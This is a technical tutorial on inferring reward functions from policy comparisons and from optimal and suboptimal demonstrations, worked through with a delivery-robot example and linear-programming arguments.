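# Learning reward constraints from comparisons of policies and from safe and unsafe demonstrations

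## Why a judgement about behaviour becomes a linear inequality on reward

Reward learning is the problem of inferring what a person wants an artificial agent to do, expressed as a reward the agent can maximise, using only evidence about behaviour, such as a demonstration or a preference between two ways of doing a job. The usual starting point is *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which describes the set of all reward functions under which an observed behaviour is optimal and identifies the size of that set as a key difficulty. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this approach to many other kinds of feedback. It treats each one as a choice among options, which rules out some of the possible reward functions if the person chooses accurately. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a short piece of algebra shows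 that these constraints are linear inequalities on the weights.

### Policies, returns and a delivery robot

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A reward function assigns a number r(s, a) to each state s and action a. The model multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the return of a policy is the expected value of that sum.

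Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and h for each step in a hazardous area. The value of h is unknown, but anyone who dislikes hazards would make it negative. Policies A to D are available now, while E uses a route that opens later. The delivery and hazard-step counts are expected discounted totals for one run.

| Policy | Deliveries | Hazard steps | Return | h = −0.1 | h = −1 | h = −3 |
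|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.5h | 0.85 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.1h | 0.79 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.2h | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E (later) | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 + 0.2h | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Among the first four policies, B is best if a hazard step hardly matters, C is best if it cancels out one delivery, and A is best if it cancels out three. The policies behave the same way in all three columns, and only h changes. So a person's opinion about which policy is better carries information about h.

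### Return as a dot product

The returns in the table are straight-line functions of h, and this holds well beyond the robot. A policy's return is the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) and so on. Every term is the reward of some state-action pair, so one can sort the terms by pair instead of by time:

return of π = sum over all (s, a) of r(s, a) × (expected discounted number of visits to (s, a) under π).

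The quantity in brackets is the policy's occupancy measure, which depends on the policy and on how the environment responds, but not on the reward. The return is the dot product of the reward vector and the occupancy vector, so for a fixed policy it is linear in the unknown reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the visits by 1 − γ so that they sum to one, which makes the dot product 1 − γ times the return. This factor never changes which of two policies is better, but it does change the size of any stated amount. At γ = 0.95, a shortfall of 0.1 in the paper's units is a shortfall of 2 in return.

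A reward with a separate number for every state-action pair has too many unknowns for most purposes, so much of the literature writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carried the weights outside the expectation in three lines and got

return of π = w · μ(π),

where μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature. The robot's pairs, such as (0.8, 0.1) for C, are exactly these counts. In practice somebody has to estimate them, which Abbeel and Ng do by averaging over recorded runs. The same linearity covers mixtures. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows A or B for the whole run has counts (0.75, 0.25), halfway between the two.

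The judgement "C is at least as good as B" then becomes w · (μ(C) − μ(B)) ≥ 0, a linear inequality with known coefficients in the unknown weights w. Some other statements about returns also give linear constraints. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of a person saying that one action's reward is 80% of the return of a certain run, which is a linear equation. A complaint that a policy's returns vary too much from run to run would not give a linear constraint, because the variance of the return is quadratic in the weights.

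### The feasible reward set

The robot's reward has two weights, so each possible reward is a point in a plane, with the weight on deliveries, w₁, on the horizontal axis and the weight on hazard steps, w₂, on the vertical one. If a person judges C at least as good as B, the difference in counts is (−0.1, −0.4), and the inequality is −0.1w₁ − 0.4w₂ ≥ 0. The points that satisfy it lie on or below a line through the origin with slope −1/4. If the person also judges C at least as good as A, the difference is (0.2, 0.1), and the points that satisfy the second inequality lie on or above a line through the origin with slope −2. The points that satisfy both form a wedge with its tip at the origin, opening to the lower right. On the vertical line w₁ = 1, the wedge runs from w₂ = −2 to w₂ = −0.25, so a hazard step lowers the reward by at least as much as a quarter of a delivery raises it, and by at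 most as much as two deliveries raise it.

With more weights, the lines become hyperplanes, the half-planes become half-spaces and the wedge becomes a cone. The rewards in this cone are called admissible, and the cone itself is the feasible reward set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "generalized behavioral equivalence class". Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set without requiring flat boundaries. In their definition, each piece of feedback determines a set of rewards that could be the true one, and the feasible set is the intersection of these sets. More feedback can therefore shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

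A feature drops out of the difference when it has the same value on both sides of the comparison. C and D both make 0.8 deliveries, so a preference for C over D determines the sign of w₂ but does not constrain w₁. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can walk over a rug or around it. If both paths end at the goal, preferring the path around the rug rules out rewards that favour walking over it but provides no information about the goal.

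In their account, the person chooses from a set of options, which is sometimes only implied, and each option stands for some robot behaviour. Pressing the off switch, for instance, is a choice between the run the robot was about to complete and the same run frozen at the moment of the press. The person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected return), where β measures how reliably choices follow the reward. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking anything but the best options goes to zero, so the choice gives hard inequalities in which the chosen behaviour's expected return is at least as high as that of every alternative. Larian and colleagues take this limit for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

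Real people have a finite β, so they sometimes pick the option with the lower return, especially when the returns are close. If the true h is −0.3, C returns 0.77 and B returns 0.75. A person with β = 100 would still pick B about 12 times in 100, and each such answer, written as an inequality, gives h ≥ −0.25, which excludes the true value.

### The zero reward and the choice of scale

Setting all the weights to zero satisfies every such comparison, because every policy then returns zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, note that this trivial solution keeps their estimated reward set from being empty. The zero reward is useless for choosing a policy, because it scores them all equally, and it also hides contradictions. Suppose somebody ranks both A and B above C. With a delivery worth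 1, the preference for B requires h ≥ −0.25 and the preference for A requires h ≤ −2. No value of h meets both conditions, but the zero reward still satisfies both preferences.

Scale is a related problem. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every return by ten and changes no ranking, so only the direction of the weight vector affects the ranking. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) therefore restricts the weights to a sphere of radius one, which also excludes zero. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute weights to sum to at most 1, and the 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues keeps each reward between −1 and 1. Both rules keep the values bounded but still allow zero. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues uses non-negative rewards that sum to one, which excludes zero but allows a constant reward. A constant reward gives every state-action pair the same value,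 so all policies tie again in their setting.

Another remedy is to require the preferred side to exceed the other by at least some δ > 0. This removes ties, but a gap of 0.1 is meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed.

For the robot, setting the delivery weight to 1 fixes the scale and measures everything in deliveries, but it also assumes that deliveries are good. If the weight could be negative, ranking A and B above C would no longer be contradictory, because weights of −1 on deliveries and +1 on hazard steps give A −0.6, B −0.4 and C −0.7. Nobody would want a robot with these weights, but ruling them out requires the normalisation or further evidence.

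### Limits on rewards and limits on behaviour

All the constraints so far restrict which rewards are admissible. Much of the safety literature uses "constraint" to mean a restriction on what the agent may do. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) describes a constrained Markov decision process as one in which a second function assigns costs to states and actions, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget. This is meant to handle requirements that reward alone does not capture, such as a cap on energy use or a safety threshold.

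Suppose the robot's safety cost is the number of hazard steps, with a limit of, say, 0.2. This forbids policy B whatever the value of h, and leaves A, C and D. The judgement that C is at least as good as B instead rules out every candidate value of h above −0.25, without forbidding any policy.

Reward constraints and safety budgets are easy to confuse because both are inequalities with a dot product of counts and weights on one side. In a reward constraint the counts are known and the weights are unknown, whereas in a safety budget the cost weights are known and the planner looks for a policy whose counts satisfy the inequality. Lazzati and Metelli separate the two by stage. Feedback determines the candidate rewards, while the cost function and its threshold belong to the planning problem solved afterwards.

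A budget also differs from a large penalty. A penalty weight sets a rate of exchange between hazard steps and deliveries. At h = −0.1, moving from C to B gains 0.1 deliveries for 0.4 extra hazard steps, a net gain of 0.06, so a robot that maximises return will make the move. A budget of 0.2 hazard steps rules it out, however many deliveries it would add. But the budget limits only an average. D's 0.2 hazard steps could mean two hazard steps in one run out of ten and none in the rest (ignoring discounting). Gan and Mandal object that an average lets safe runs offset hazardous ones, and lets safety early in a run offset hazards later. They instead propose imposing a bound afresh after every history the agent might reach.

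### What the inequalities take for granted

Intersecting the half-spaces makes sense only if all the evidence comes from a single reward. Otherwise, the intersection can be non-empty and show no sign of a problem. Suppose one person, with h = −0.1, judged that C beats A, and another, with h = −3, judged that C beats B. The table confirms that each judgement is correct under that person's reward. The intersection is again the interval from −2 to −0.25, which contains neither person's reward.

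A single scalar reward may be unable to represent even one person's preferences. Someone who puts safety strictly first would give up any number of deliveries to avoid even the smallest increase in exposure to hazard, and no finite h reproduces that choice in every case. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences cannot be represented by a single reward and require a two-dimensional one, whose first component takes absolute priority over the second.

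The reward must also depend only on the current state and action, never on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward. One is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, on a grid where the state records only position. Another is to use each action in exactly one state, in an environment with two states and two actions. Linearity explains why this second task has no such reward, at least in the simple case where actions do not affect which state comes next. The returns of the two acceptable policies then add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, so if the acceptable pair is optimal, the other pair must be optimal too. Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and in nearly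 every setting some of the sets had no reward that would make exactly those policies optimal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports exactly which preferences between policies do fit. They must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the textbook conditions under which choosing among gambles amounts to maximising an expected number, and a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth requires that putting the same extra step in front of two outcomes shrinks the difference in their value by the factor γ. The safety-first person above violates continuity, one of the first four axioms.

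Finally, the features must capture what the true reward depends on. The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be any function of state and action, including a nonlinear one. Shi and Knox suggest finding candidate features by asking why each stated objective matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and then choosing something measurable, such as trip duration, to represent the answer. If the features miss part of the true reward, Abbeel and Ng show that their method, which imitates an expert's feature counts, has a loss relative to the expert that is at most proportional to the largest reward the features fail to account for.

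An inequality on the weights has no such protection. Suppose the true h is −0.5, and policy C also makes a noise at night that the person dislikes as much as losing 0.2 deliveries. C is then worth 0.55 to the person and A is worth 0.6, so they prefer A. If the features omit noise, this preference becomes h ≤ −2, which removes the true value from the feasible set.

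## Turning a comparison of two policies into an inequality

Suppose a person says that policy A is better than policy B. Four steps turn this answer into a constraint on the reward.

1. Run both policies many times in the same environment, with starting states drawn in the same way, and record the runs.
2. In each run, add up the discounted amount of every feature, then average over the runs of each policy. The averages estimate the feature counts μ(A) and μ(B).
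3. Subtract one from the other to get μ(A) − μ(B).
4. Require w · (μ(A) − μ(B)) ≥ 0.

For the robot, the difference between A and B is (−0.3, −0.5), because A makes 0.3 fewer deliveries and spends 0.5 fewer steps in the hazardous area. With a delivery worth 1, the inequality is −0.3 − 0.5h ≥ 0, or h ≤ −0.6. If the person also says that C is better than A, which gives h ≥ −2 as before, the two answers together put the penalty for a hazard step between 0.6 and 2 deliveries. Asking whether C is better than B would add nothing, because that inequality is the sum of the other two.

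If the reward has a separate number for every state-action pair, step 2 estimates an occupancy measure instead, as in the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues. A recording that stops after H steps leaves out a share γ^H of the total discounted weight, unless the task is over by then. At γ = 0.95, this share is 36% for a recording of 20 steps and 13% for one of 40 steps.

The procedure needs runs of the two policies but no model of how the environment responds to other behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli also allow each comparison to come from a different environment, as long as the states and actions are the same. But the two policies within a comparison must run under the same conditions. If A ran on quiet days and B on busy ones, part of the difference in counts would be due to traffic.

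### Comparing averages and comparing single runs

A trajectory comparison is a judgement about two single runs, and it gives an inequality of the same form, with the counts from those runs in place of the averages. When outcomes depend on luck, the policy judged better can produce the run judged worse.

For a person with h = −3, policy A returns 0.6 and policy D returns 0.2, so this person should prefer A. Suppose that there is no discounting, that a run contains at most one delivery, that deliveries are independent of hazards, and that D enters the hazardous area in one run out of ten, for two steps each time. If the person compares one random run of each policy, D's run is better in 29% of the pairs, A's run is better in 21%, and the rest are ties. D wins more often because it delivers more often and most of its runs are free of hazards, but its average return is lower because each hazardous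 run loses as much reward as six deliveries earn.

Each of these verdicts is correct about the two runs it compares. If D's run has a delivery and A's has nothing, the difference in counts is (1, 0), and the inequality only requires deliveries to be good. Applying the verdict to the policies' average counts would be a mistake. Those averages differ by (0.2, 0.2), which would give h ≥ −1 and exclude the true value. Taking the majority verdict over more pairs would not help, since the majority favours D.

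Comparisons of single runs give valid constraints if each comparison uses the counts from its own two runs, but it can take many of them to show how heavily to penalize a rare event. In this example, the only pairs that force h below zero compare a run of A without a delivery to a run of D with a delivery and two hazard steps. Preferring the run of A gives −1 − 2h ≥ 0, or h ≤ −0.5. About three in a hundred pairs are of this kind.

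The judge must see enough runs of both policies to compare their averages. Lazzati and Metelli describe showing a person many videos of each of two drivers and asking who drives better. The number of runs needed depends on the rarest event that matters. A sample of ten runs of D has a 35% chance of containing no hazard, and a sample of thirty has a 4% chance. The judge must also weight each outcome by how often it occurs. The inequality does not describe the answer of a judge who decides by the worst run they remember.

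One could instead show the judge the average counts, such as "60% of runs deliver, with no hazard steps". Luck in individual runs would then not affect the answer. The judge would also answer only from the features shown, so the noise at night that spoiled an inequality earlier would no longer distort the answer, but we would not learn that the judge minds the noise.

### Who compared policies first

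*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, first presented in 2009) lists "direct comparison of policies" among the questions one could ask a user, well before Lazzati and Metelli presented policy comparison as a new type of feedback in 2025. The paper also describes a feasible reward set bounded by linear inequalities and writes a policy's value as the dot product of reward and visit frequencies. Regan and Boutilier's own method instead asks the user a simpler question, whether the reward of a single state-action pair is at least some number b.

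Preference-based policy search came close from another direction. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind, where an expert can neither write down a reward nor demonstrate the task but can still say which behaviour looks better. In the method they build on, the robot shows one run of each new policy and the expert ranks it against the best run so far. Each ranking becomes the inequality

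w · u(better run) − w · u(worse run) ≥ 1 − ξ,

where u holds the share of time the run spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, and ξ ≥ 0 is slack that the method keeps small. The score of a policy is then the expected value of w · u over its runs. The expert's answers therefore constrain the weights through the counts of the runs the expert saw, and the averaging over luck comes afterwards, when the weights are known. This avoids the mistake in the example with A and D. On two test problems, balancing a cancer treatment and driving an underpowered car up a hill, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

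*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also illustrates the difference between asking about policies and asking about runs. It applies a 2020 method by Wilde and colleagues for choosing which two policies a person should compare, but the person compares runs sampled from those policies.

The inequality on average counts already appears in the 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues. One of their proofs starts from an ordering of policies, computes each policy's discounted visits, and requires the reward's dot product with these visits to fall from each policy to the next. A linear program then finds a reward that produces the ordering, if one exists. Their purpose is reward design, where the designer knows the desired ordering and can use any reward that produces it. In reward learning, the answers come from one particular unknown reward, so the whole set of solutions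 matters. Lazzati and Metelli add the use of the inequality as evidence about the judge's own reward, with estimates from recorded runs and a bound on how many runs are needed.

### Ties, minimum gaps and chains of gaps

The inequality with ≥ 0 allows rewards under which A and B tie, but someone who says "better" usually means strictly better. A linear program cannot use a strict inequality directly, because the best point may lie on the boundary that the strict inequality excludes. Abel and colleagues therefore require a minimum gap ε > 0. The size of ε does not matter as long as the reward can be scaled freely. The 1 in Akrour and colleagues' inequality serves the same purpose, and their method then looks for small weights that satisfy the inequality.

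When the scale is fixed, the size of the gap constrains the reward. Suppose the person says that A is better than B by at least 0.1 deliveries, and that C is better than A by at least 0.1. The inequalities become −0.3 − 0.5h ≥ 0.1 and 0.2 + 0.1h ≥ 0.1, so h lies between −1 and −0.8. Without the gaps, h could be between −2 and −0.6.

That is a large gain in precision, but only if the person meant the number. Someone with h = −1.2 agrees with both rankings but prefers C to A by only 0.08, so an analyst who adds a gap of 0.1 to avoid ties excludes this person's reward. If the analyst uses the same gap for both rankings and sets it above about 0.117, no value of h satisfies both inequalities.

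In the 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues, the person gives a graded answer y between −1 and 1 about two runs, and the preferred run's return must exceed the other's by at least c|y|, where c is a constant that sets the scale. In their simulations, adding graded answers to demonstrations worked better than adding plain answers. But the graded answers always had the right sign and were never larger than a fifth of the true difference in return, while the paper's appendix describes the plain answers as noisy choices. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the graded answers being less noisy.

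Kim and colleagues (2026) set minimum gaps in return between pairs of demonstrators, under rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. Choosing a sensible gap in these units takes some care. Their grid-world has 400 cells and five actions, so there are 2,000 state-action pairs with an average reward of 0.0005. A return in these units is a weighted average of rewards, so two policies can differ by 0.1 only if at least one state-action pair has a reward of 0.1 or more, which is 200 times the average.

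Gaps also add up along a chain. If policy 0 beats policy 1 by at least ε₁, policy 1 beats policy 2 by at least ε₂, and so on down to policy m, then summing the inequalities cancels every policy in the middle and leaves

r · (d₀ − dₘ) ≥ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ,

where d₀ and dₘ are the occupancy measures at the two ends. The best possible policy returns at least as much as policy 0, and the worst returns no more than policy m. So under every admissible reward, the range from the worst return to the best is at least the sum of the gaps. A constant reward has a range of zero, so a single chain with a positive total rules it out.

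In the robot example, C beats A by at least 0.1 and A beats B by at least 0.1, so the range of returns across policies A to D must be at least 0.2. The smallest range that any admissible h produces is 0.22, at h = −0.8, where C returns 0.72 and B returns 0.5.

The sum follows from the existing inequalities, so it does not narrow the feasible set further. It guarantees that an admissible reward distinguishes between policies, but not that it ranks the right policy highest. If the person overstates every gap a little, those errors add up in the sum.

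### Choice probabilities in place of certain answers

The hard inequality assumes that the person never picks the worse policy. The usual alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues for two options. The probability of choosing A over B is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (return of A − return of B))).

If q is known, the difference in returns equals ln(q / (1 − q)) / β. This equation is linear in the reward, so a single comparison confines the robot's weights to a line, whereas the hard inequality confines them to half of the plane. Lazzati and Metelli also include this version of policy comparison, with β = 1.

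The equation is accurate only if the value of β is accurate. Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time. With β = 1, the difference in returns is about 1 and h is about −2.6. With β = 10, the difference is about 0.1 and h is about −0.8. The hard inequality gives h ≤ −0.6 in both cases.

With a second choice probability, we can find h without knowing β, if the same β applies to both questions. Suppose the person chooses A over B 88% of the time and C over A 73% of the time. The log-odds are then about 2 and 1, so A's lead over B must be twice C's lead over A. This means −0.3 − 0.5h = 2 × (0.2 + 0.1h), which gives h = −1 for any β. We can therefore use the frequency of mistakes to infer how far apart the policies are, which we can't do with the hard inequality.

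In practice, nobody observes q, because a person who is asked the same question repeatedly will remember their first answer, and different people may have different rewards. Usually we have only a few answers to different questions, and the standard method picks the reward that makes those answers most probable. This maximum-likelihood reward can contradict the answers used to fit it, even when they are consistent with each other.

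The two original answers were A over B and C over A. With β = 10, their likelihood is highest at h ≈ −1.15, inside the interval from −2 to −0.6. With β = 1, it is highest at h ≈ −4.7, where A is better than C, which contradicts the second answer. Moving h from −2 to −4.7 with β = 1 raises the model's probability of "A over B" from 0.67 to 0.89 and lowers that of "C over A" from 0.50 to 0.43, so their product, the likelihood, increases.

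The 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues proves that this can happen with any amount of data. Suppose a person ranks three actions, a₃ over a₂ over a₁, and never makes a mistake. They compare a₁ with a₂ more than roughly 40 times as often as a₂ with a₃, and never compare a₁ with a₃. If the size of the rewards is limited, the likelihood method ranks a₂ highest, and so does a more cautious version that penalises actions with little data. With hard inequalities, one comparison of a₂ with a₃ is enough to get the order right.

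The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues gives another counterexample, in which the model compares average behaviour. One demonstrator always takes the best action, a₁. Two others mostly take a₂, and a fourth takes a₃. The comparisons rank each of the first three above the fourth, and the likelihood method gives all the reward to a₂. But that reward satisfies all three comparisons as weak inequalities, with a tie between a₁ and a₃. The paper's method excludes it by separately declaring the first demonstrator optimal. The example therefore supports using that declaration more than it supports preferring hard comparisons to the Bradley-Terry model.

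The simulations in the 2024 paper also favour hard constraints. In random environments with ten states and two actions, the linear program's error fell faster than the cautious likelihood method's as comparisons were added. The simulated person always picked the run with the higher return, so every inequality was correct, and the likelihood method allowed for random mistakes that never occurred. If the person does make mistakes, a single wrong answer can make the linear program exclude the true reward, whereas in the likelihood method later answers can outweigh it. Which method is safer depends on how often people err when the policies are close in return, which these experiments do not measure.

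### Counts from a small number of runs

A correct answer can still give a wrong inequality if the counts are wrong. Suppose a person with h = −1 knows both policies well and correctly says that A is better than B. The analyst records ten runs of each. By chance, A delivers in five of its runs and spends no hazard steps, while B delivers in all ten and spends four hazard steps in total. The estimated difference is (−0.5, −0.4), but the true one is (−0.3, −0.5). The inequality becomes h ≤ −1.25, which excludes the person's actual value of −1.

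In the plane of the two weights, the boundary still passes through the origin, but its slope has changed from −0.6 to −1.25. Chance can also tilt the boundary the other way. If A delivers seven times, B delivers eight times and B has six hazard steps, the inequality becomes h ≤ −0.17, which is true but much weaker than the answer justifies.

The size of the tilt depends on the pair of policies as well as the number of runs. If a run contains at most one delivery and one hazard step, independent of each other, then with 100 runs of each policy, the limit on h from "A over B" has a standard error of about 0.13 around −0.6, and the limit from "C over A" has a standard error of about 0.9 around −2. The limit is the difference in deliveries divided by the difference in hazard steps. C and A differ by only 0.1 hazard steps, so a small error in the counts changes their limit a lot.

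One protection is to loosen the inequality until it holds for every difference in counts that is plausible given the data. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded quantities, tells us how much to allow for error in each count. With 1,000 runs of each policy, the estimates of the three uncertain counts (A's deliveries, B's deliveries and B's hazard steps) are all within 0.049 of their true values with probability at least 95%. In the worst case within these limits, "A over B" gives h ≤ −0.37. With 100 runs of each policy, the allowance is 0.155, and the loosened inequality excludes no negative value of h.

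Lazzati and Metelli use the same bound to prove how many runs are enough for their method. This worst-case number grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, the fifth power of the run length, and the inverse square of the acceptable error. Their experiment used the exact policies and environment, so it does not show how many runs a practical problem needs.

Fewer runs are needed if the judge and the analyst look at the same ones. Suppose the person with h = −1 had judged the policies by watching the ten unlucky runs of each. A's runs average 0.5 and B's average 0.6, so the person would have preferred B, and the inequality would have been h ≥ −1.25, which h = −1 satisfies. The counts are then exact for what the person judged, however few runs there are. The smallest case is a comparison of two single runs, which needs no estimate.

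## Turning demonstrations into inequalities

A person can also show how a task should be done. If we assume the demonstration is optimal, the demonstrated policy must return at least as much as every other policy the person could have used. This gives one inequality for each alternative.

Suppose an operator who can choose between A, B, C and D steers the robot according to policy C. As before, C is at least as good as A if h ≥ −2, and at least as good as B if h ≤ −0.25. It is at least as good as D if −0.1h ≥ 0, or h ≤ 0, which does not narrow the interval −2 ≤ h ≤ −0.25. Comparing C with mixtures of the four policies doesn't narrow it either, because a mixture's return is an average of their returns and cannot exceed the highest.

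The demonstration relies on a stronger assumption than the two comparisons that gave the same interval. A judge comparing C with B needs to know only those two policies, whereas the operator must have known about all the alternatives and been free to use them. Suppose the analyst adds policy E to the list, although its route was still closed. The inequality −0.15 − 0.1h ≥ 0 then gives h ≤ −1.5, which excludes h = −1, even though an operator with that value was right to choose C from the four policies. The same happens if the route was open but the operator had never heard of it. A safety budget also reduces the operator's alternatives, so the inequalities against the policies it forbids need not hold.

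### A value function in place of the list of alternatives

The list of alternative policies is usually far too long to write out. A robot that passes ten junctions with two choices at each has 1,024 deterministic policies, and the number of policies for a grid of 400 cells with five actions in each has 280 digits. Linear programming replaces this list with one inequality per state-action pair, or 20 inequalities for the junctions and 2,000 for the grid.

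The replacement needs one extra unknown number v(s) for each state s. A reward r makes the demonstrator optimal exactly when some v satisfies two conditions:

1. v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v of the next state), for every state s and action a;
2. expected v of the starting state = the demonstrator's return.

Condition 1 consists of the Bellman inequalities. They make v a ceiling on what any policy can earn. To see this, let g(s, a) be the amount by which the left side exceeds the right, and add up the discounted values of g along a run of any policy. Each step subtracts γ times the value of the next state, and the following step adds the same amount back, so all the v terms cancel except the one at the start. In expectation, this leaves

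starting value − return of π = sum over all (s, a) of g(s, a) × (expected discounted number of visits to (s, a) under π).

Neither g nor the number of visits can be negative, so the starting value is at least as high as the return of every policy. If the starting value also equals the demonstrator's return, as condition 2 requires, no policy can do better than the demonstrator.

Conversely, suppose the demonstrator is optimal, and let v(s) be the best return that any policy can achieve from s. This v satisfies the Bellman inequalities because no first action from s can lead to a return above v(s). The expected value of v at the starting state is the best return overall, which the demonstrator achieves.

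This is an instance of linear-programming duality. Finding the best policy is a linear program that chooses an occupancy measure to maximise return. Its constraints require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other visits. Every such maximisation has a dual, which is a minimisation with one variable for each constraint and the same optimal value. Here the dual variables are the v(s), and the dual minimises the starting value subject to the Bellman inequalities. A demonstrator's visits automatically satisfy the constraints on visits, so the demonstrator is optimal exactly when their return equals the dual's minimum.

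For the robot, we can treat the choice among the four policies as a single decision. Then v is one number that must be at least as large as each of 0.6, 0.9 + 0.5h, 0.8 + 0.1h and 0.8 + 0.2h. It must also equal 0.8 + 0.1h, because the operator chose C. Substituting 0.8 + 0.1h for v gives the three inequalities above.

If we know the transition probabilities, both conditions are linear in r and v together, so a linear program can search for the two at once. Rearranging the definition of g also shows how much a demonstration leaves open:

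r(s, a) = v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state) − g(s, a).

Any choice of v gives a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal, as long as g is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and non-negative for the others. We can therefore infer from a demonstration which actions lose nothing, but not how much the other actions lose.

### What a weaker demonstrator adds

A suboptimality bound relaxes condition 2 by letting the starting value exceed the demonstrator's return by up to ε rather than equal it. If the operator who follows C may be up to 0.05 short of the best return, the inequality against A becomes 0.2 + 0.1h ≥ −0.05 and the one against B becomes −0.1 − 0.4h ≥ −0.05. The interval widens to −2.5 ≤ h ≤ −0.125.

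For a single demonstrator, a bound above zero only loses information. But a weaker demonstrator can add information to that from an optimal one. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, with racing drivers of different skill as its example. Suppose one operator follows C, which is optimal, and another follows B, which falls short by at most 0.4. The second operator adds the constraint −0.1 − 0.4h ≤ 0.4, or h ≥ −1.25, so the interval shrinks from [−2, −0.25] to [−1.25, −0.25]. B spends more time in the hazardous area than any other policy, so if B is not much worse than C, the penalty for hazards cannot be very large.

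In general, the weaker expert's bound limits the discounted sum of g over the steps where that expert takes an action the optimal expert avoids. This partly answers how much those actions lose, which the optimal demonstration left open. An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no constraint. A bound of 1/(1 − γ) or more also adds no constraint, because rewards between 0 and 1 cannot produce a larger shortfall. In an example with two unknown rewards, a bound of 0.5 removes a quarter of the area of the feasible set.

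Poiani and colleagues also cover experts known to be suboptimal by at least some amount. If B is at least 0.2 worse than C, then h ≤ −0.75. This inequality is linear because the optimal policy is known. Without an optimal demonstrator, we would only know that some policy beats B by at least 0.2, and the rewards that satisfy this condition need not form a convex set.

Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set is, in the worst case, at least as hard as estimating the set for the optimal expert alone, and that it can take many more samples if the weaker experts rarely choose some of their actions.

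### Several imperfect demonstrators and no optimal one

The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues removes the optimal expert altogether. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound ε_k, and a reward is feasible if some v satisfies the Bellman inequalities and

starting value − return of demonstrator k ≤ ε_k, for every k.

The same v applies to every demonstrator because the best possible return depends on the reward, not on the demonstrator. Each new demonstrator therefore adds a single inequality to the linear program.

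Suppose the true h is −1, so C is the best of the four policies, with a return of 0.7. A cautious operator follows A, which is 0.1 short of the best, and declares a bound of 0.15. A reckless operator follows B, which is 0.3 short, and declares a bound of 0.4. The cautious operator's bound gives h ≤ −0.5, and the reckless operator's gives h ≥ −1.25. C is the best policy under every h between −1.25 and −0.5, so the two demonstrations are enough to identify it even though neither operator followed it.

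Adding a demonstrator, like adding any other evidence, cannot enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's shortfall would exceed their declared bound under some reward still in the set. For example, an operator who follows D with a bound of 0.2 adds only the constraint h ≥ −2, so the interval stays the same.

The paper also gives a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall on state-action pairs nobody has visited before, and n the number of pairs already visited. The set shrinks if the new bound is below α/n. The proof uses a reward that is equal on all the already visited pairs and zero elsewhere. Under this reward, every earlier demonstrator is optimal and the new one falls short by exactly α/n. The condition is demanding: with 400 visited pairs, even a demonstrator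 who visits only new ones would need a bound below 0.0025. That threshold is small partly because the paper makes all the rewards sum to one.

### When the remaining rewards point to the right policy

A smaller set is useful only if it contains the right rewards. Kim and colleagues measure the error of a feasible set by the most that the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under any one reward in the set. If this error is zero, every reward in the set makes the truly optimal policy optimal. They prove two upper limits on the error, both assuming that the declared bounds exclude none of the rewards they want to recover.

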